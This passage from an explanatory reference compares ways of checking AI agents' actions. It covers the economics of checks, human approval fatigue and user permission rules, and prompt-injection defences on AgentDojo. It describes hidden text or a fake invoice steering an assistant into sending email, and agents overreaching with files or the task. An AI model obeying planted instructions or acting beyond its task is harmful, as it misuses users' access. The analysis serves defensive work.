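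The disclosure policy also has a security benefit for an agent. If hidden text leads the assistant to write to a stranger, Ana sees no approval screen that she might click through, whereas OAuth's step-up procedure can turn a refusal into a request for wider access. Ana would still be asked about an email to Dana if the hidden text named her, and would have to notice that she never requested it.

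The service records which credentials the requester has supplied or declined, so it never asks for the same one twice. Each round adds to these records, so the exchange must end. In one scenario, the service asks a senior scientist for a junior scientist's credential, because that is the least powerful role that would be sufficient. She declines, and it asks for the senior one. Koshutanski and Massacci prove that a requester gets access only with sufficient credentials. They also prove that a cooperative requester who has sufficient credentials will get access, provided that the service may ask for every credential that could help. Ana's company deliberately doesn't meet this condition, because its service never asks about reporting lines. If the personnel records omit a real manager, the service refuses the email.

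Additional credentials can also work against the requester when a policy contains prohibitions. *Abduction and Deduction in Logic Programming for Access Control for Autonomic Systems* (Koshutanski and Massacci, 2005) handles this by having the service ask the requester to withdraw the conflicting credentials.

Their later prototype handled a request with 100 certificates in about a second on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and the access decision took less than a tenth of that time. But the service could ask for only 13 facts, however many certificates the requester sent. Thirteen facts have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible subsets, and each further fact doubles that number, so the test gives little evidence of how the prototype would perform with larger policies.

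### When a check is worth its cost

Every check costs something to run and will sometimes block a legitimate request. The formula below is this reference's own illustration of that trade-off, and its figures are invented. Let *q* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *H* the harm that one of them would do. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *f* the share of good requests it blocks, and *B* the cost of blocking one. The check pays when:

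*qdH* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*fB*

The left side is the average harm prevented per request. The right side is the average cost of checking and of wrongful blocks.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, a check wrongly blocks 2% of good requests, and each wrongful block costs $2. A machine check catches 95% of bad requests for $0.0001 each. A person catches 30% and costs $0.50 in time. The net benefit per request is:

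| Harm of a bad request | Machine check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | −$0.04 | −$0.54 |
| $1,000 | +$0.91 | −$0.24 |
| $5,000 | +$4.71 | +$0.96 |

The machine check breaks even at a harm of about $42, and the human check at about $1,800. Nearly all of the machine check's cost comes from wrongful blocks, so making it more accurate would help far more than making it faster. Reading a public web page can do very little harm, so a broad advance grant is sensible there.

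Even when the harm is $5,000, adding a human check to the machine check isn't worth the cost on the table's figures. The machine already catches 95% of the bad requests, so few remain for the person to find. If the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's, the human check is worth its cost only when the harm exceeds about $35,000. The formula also treats *q* and *d* as fixed, but an attacker who learns which bad requests a check misses will send more of them.

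### People as the check

Android has combined advance grants with checks on request since 2015. Before then, an app listed its permissions at installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. Since Android 6.0, apps ask for sensitive permissions, such as the camera or location, while they are running, and the user can refuse one and keep the app. Apps still get harmless permissions at installation. Later versions let the user allow some kinds of access "only this time".

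A permission request made during use gives the user more context than a list shown at installation, but it also interrupts them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people don't always understand the requests they are shown and pay less attention to repeated warnings. A phone app usually needs a few approvals in total, while a programming agent can ask for dozens in a day.

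Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure in an earlier Anthropic post was 93%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were bad. Measuring how well people review requires showing them requests they should refuse.

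Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. In the formula, a 13.6% refusal rate raises the harm at which the human check breaks even from $1,800 to about $4,000, and a 5% rate raises it to about $10,800. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but a difference of 75 percentage points is too large to explain by those conditions alone.

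Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Of the 203 developers that Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for usage.

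Prompts can also hide what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

People do better with plain descriptions and a short session. That was the setting in which Yan compared three arrangements with 113 people from outside the software industry, in a study published as Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, of which seven went beyond the assigned task:

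| Arrangement | Unwanted actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user sets standing rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The standing rules did worst because most of them put off the decision. For each of four kinds of action, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test that explanation. Some of this group were also recruited later than the others, and more than a third of the actions in the study were unwanted, far more than a real user would meet. The study still shows that adding an advance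 stage to a check can weaken protection.

Human attention may be better spent on larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Meanwhile, companies are requiring fewer approvals. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

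### Advance and per-call defences on the same tasks

Palumbo and colleagues compared an advance grant with a check on each call, using the same agent and AgentDojo tasks for both. For the advance grant, a language model read the user's request and chose the tools the agent could use, before the agent read anything else. For the check on each call, FORGE applied provenance rules based on whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. In all the runs below, the agent also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results. This reminder alone had reduced attack success from 25.2% to 14.1%.

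| Further defence | Utility with no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Provenance rules at each call | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Choosing tools in advance reduced utility by 10.3 points and prevented most of the attacks. The provenance rules reduced utility by 10.9 points more than that, and attack success by 2.2 points more. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack and a failed task costs $2, the decision formula favours choosing tools in advance over no further defence once a successful attack would cost more than about $1,900. It favours the provenance rules over choosing tools in advance only if an attack would cost more than about $9,900. Both figures ignore differences in utility during attacks. Palumbo and colleagues didn't test the two defences together.

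The 0.9% attack success rate slightly understates how well the provenance rules work, because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked the call. Excluding those attacks, the rate is 0.2%, and the remaining attacks affected only the agent's written reply. The rules increased the median running time by about 6% but the mean by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, because a minority of runs took much longer.

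The agent in all these runs was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the percentages are limited evidence about current agents. Newer models vary widely in how often they follow planted instructions. In the independent tests that Anthropic commissioned, with no reviewing component, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model rarely follows planted instructions, choosing its tools in advance would prevent few attacks but could still withhold a tool that the task needs. A newer model may also recover better from a refusal, which would reduce the utility lost to the provenance rules.

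Results for GPT-4o depend heavily on the test setup. Without defences, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time in Palumbo and colleagues' runs and 45.6% in Suresh and Gao's, so AgentCap's 5.1% and FORGE's 0.9% don't show which system is safer. The attacks in the FORGE comparison were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who knew that Ana's assistant had only read_page and send_email would plant an instruction that needs only those two, such as the fake invoice for Ben.
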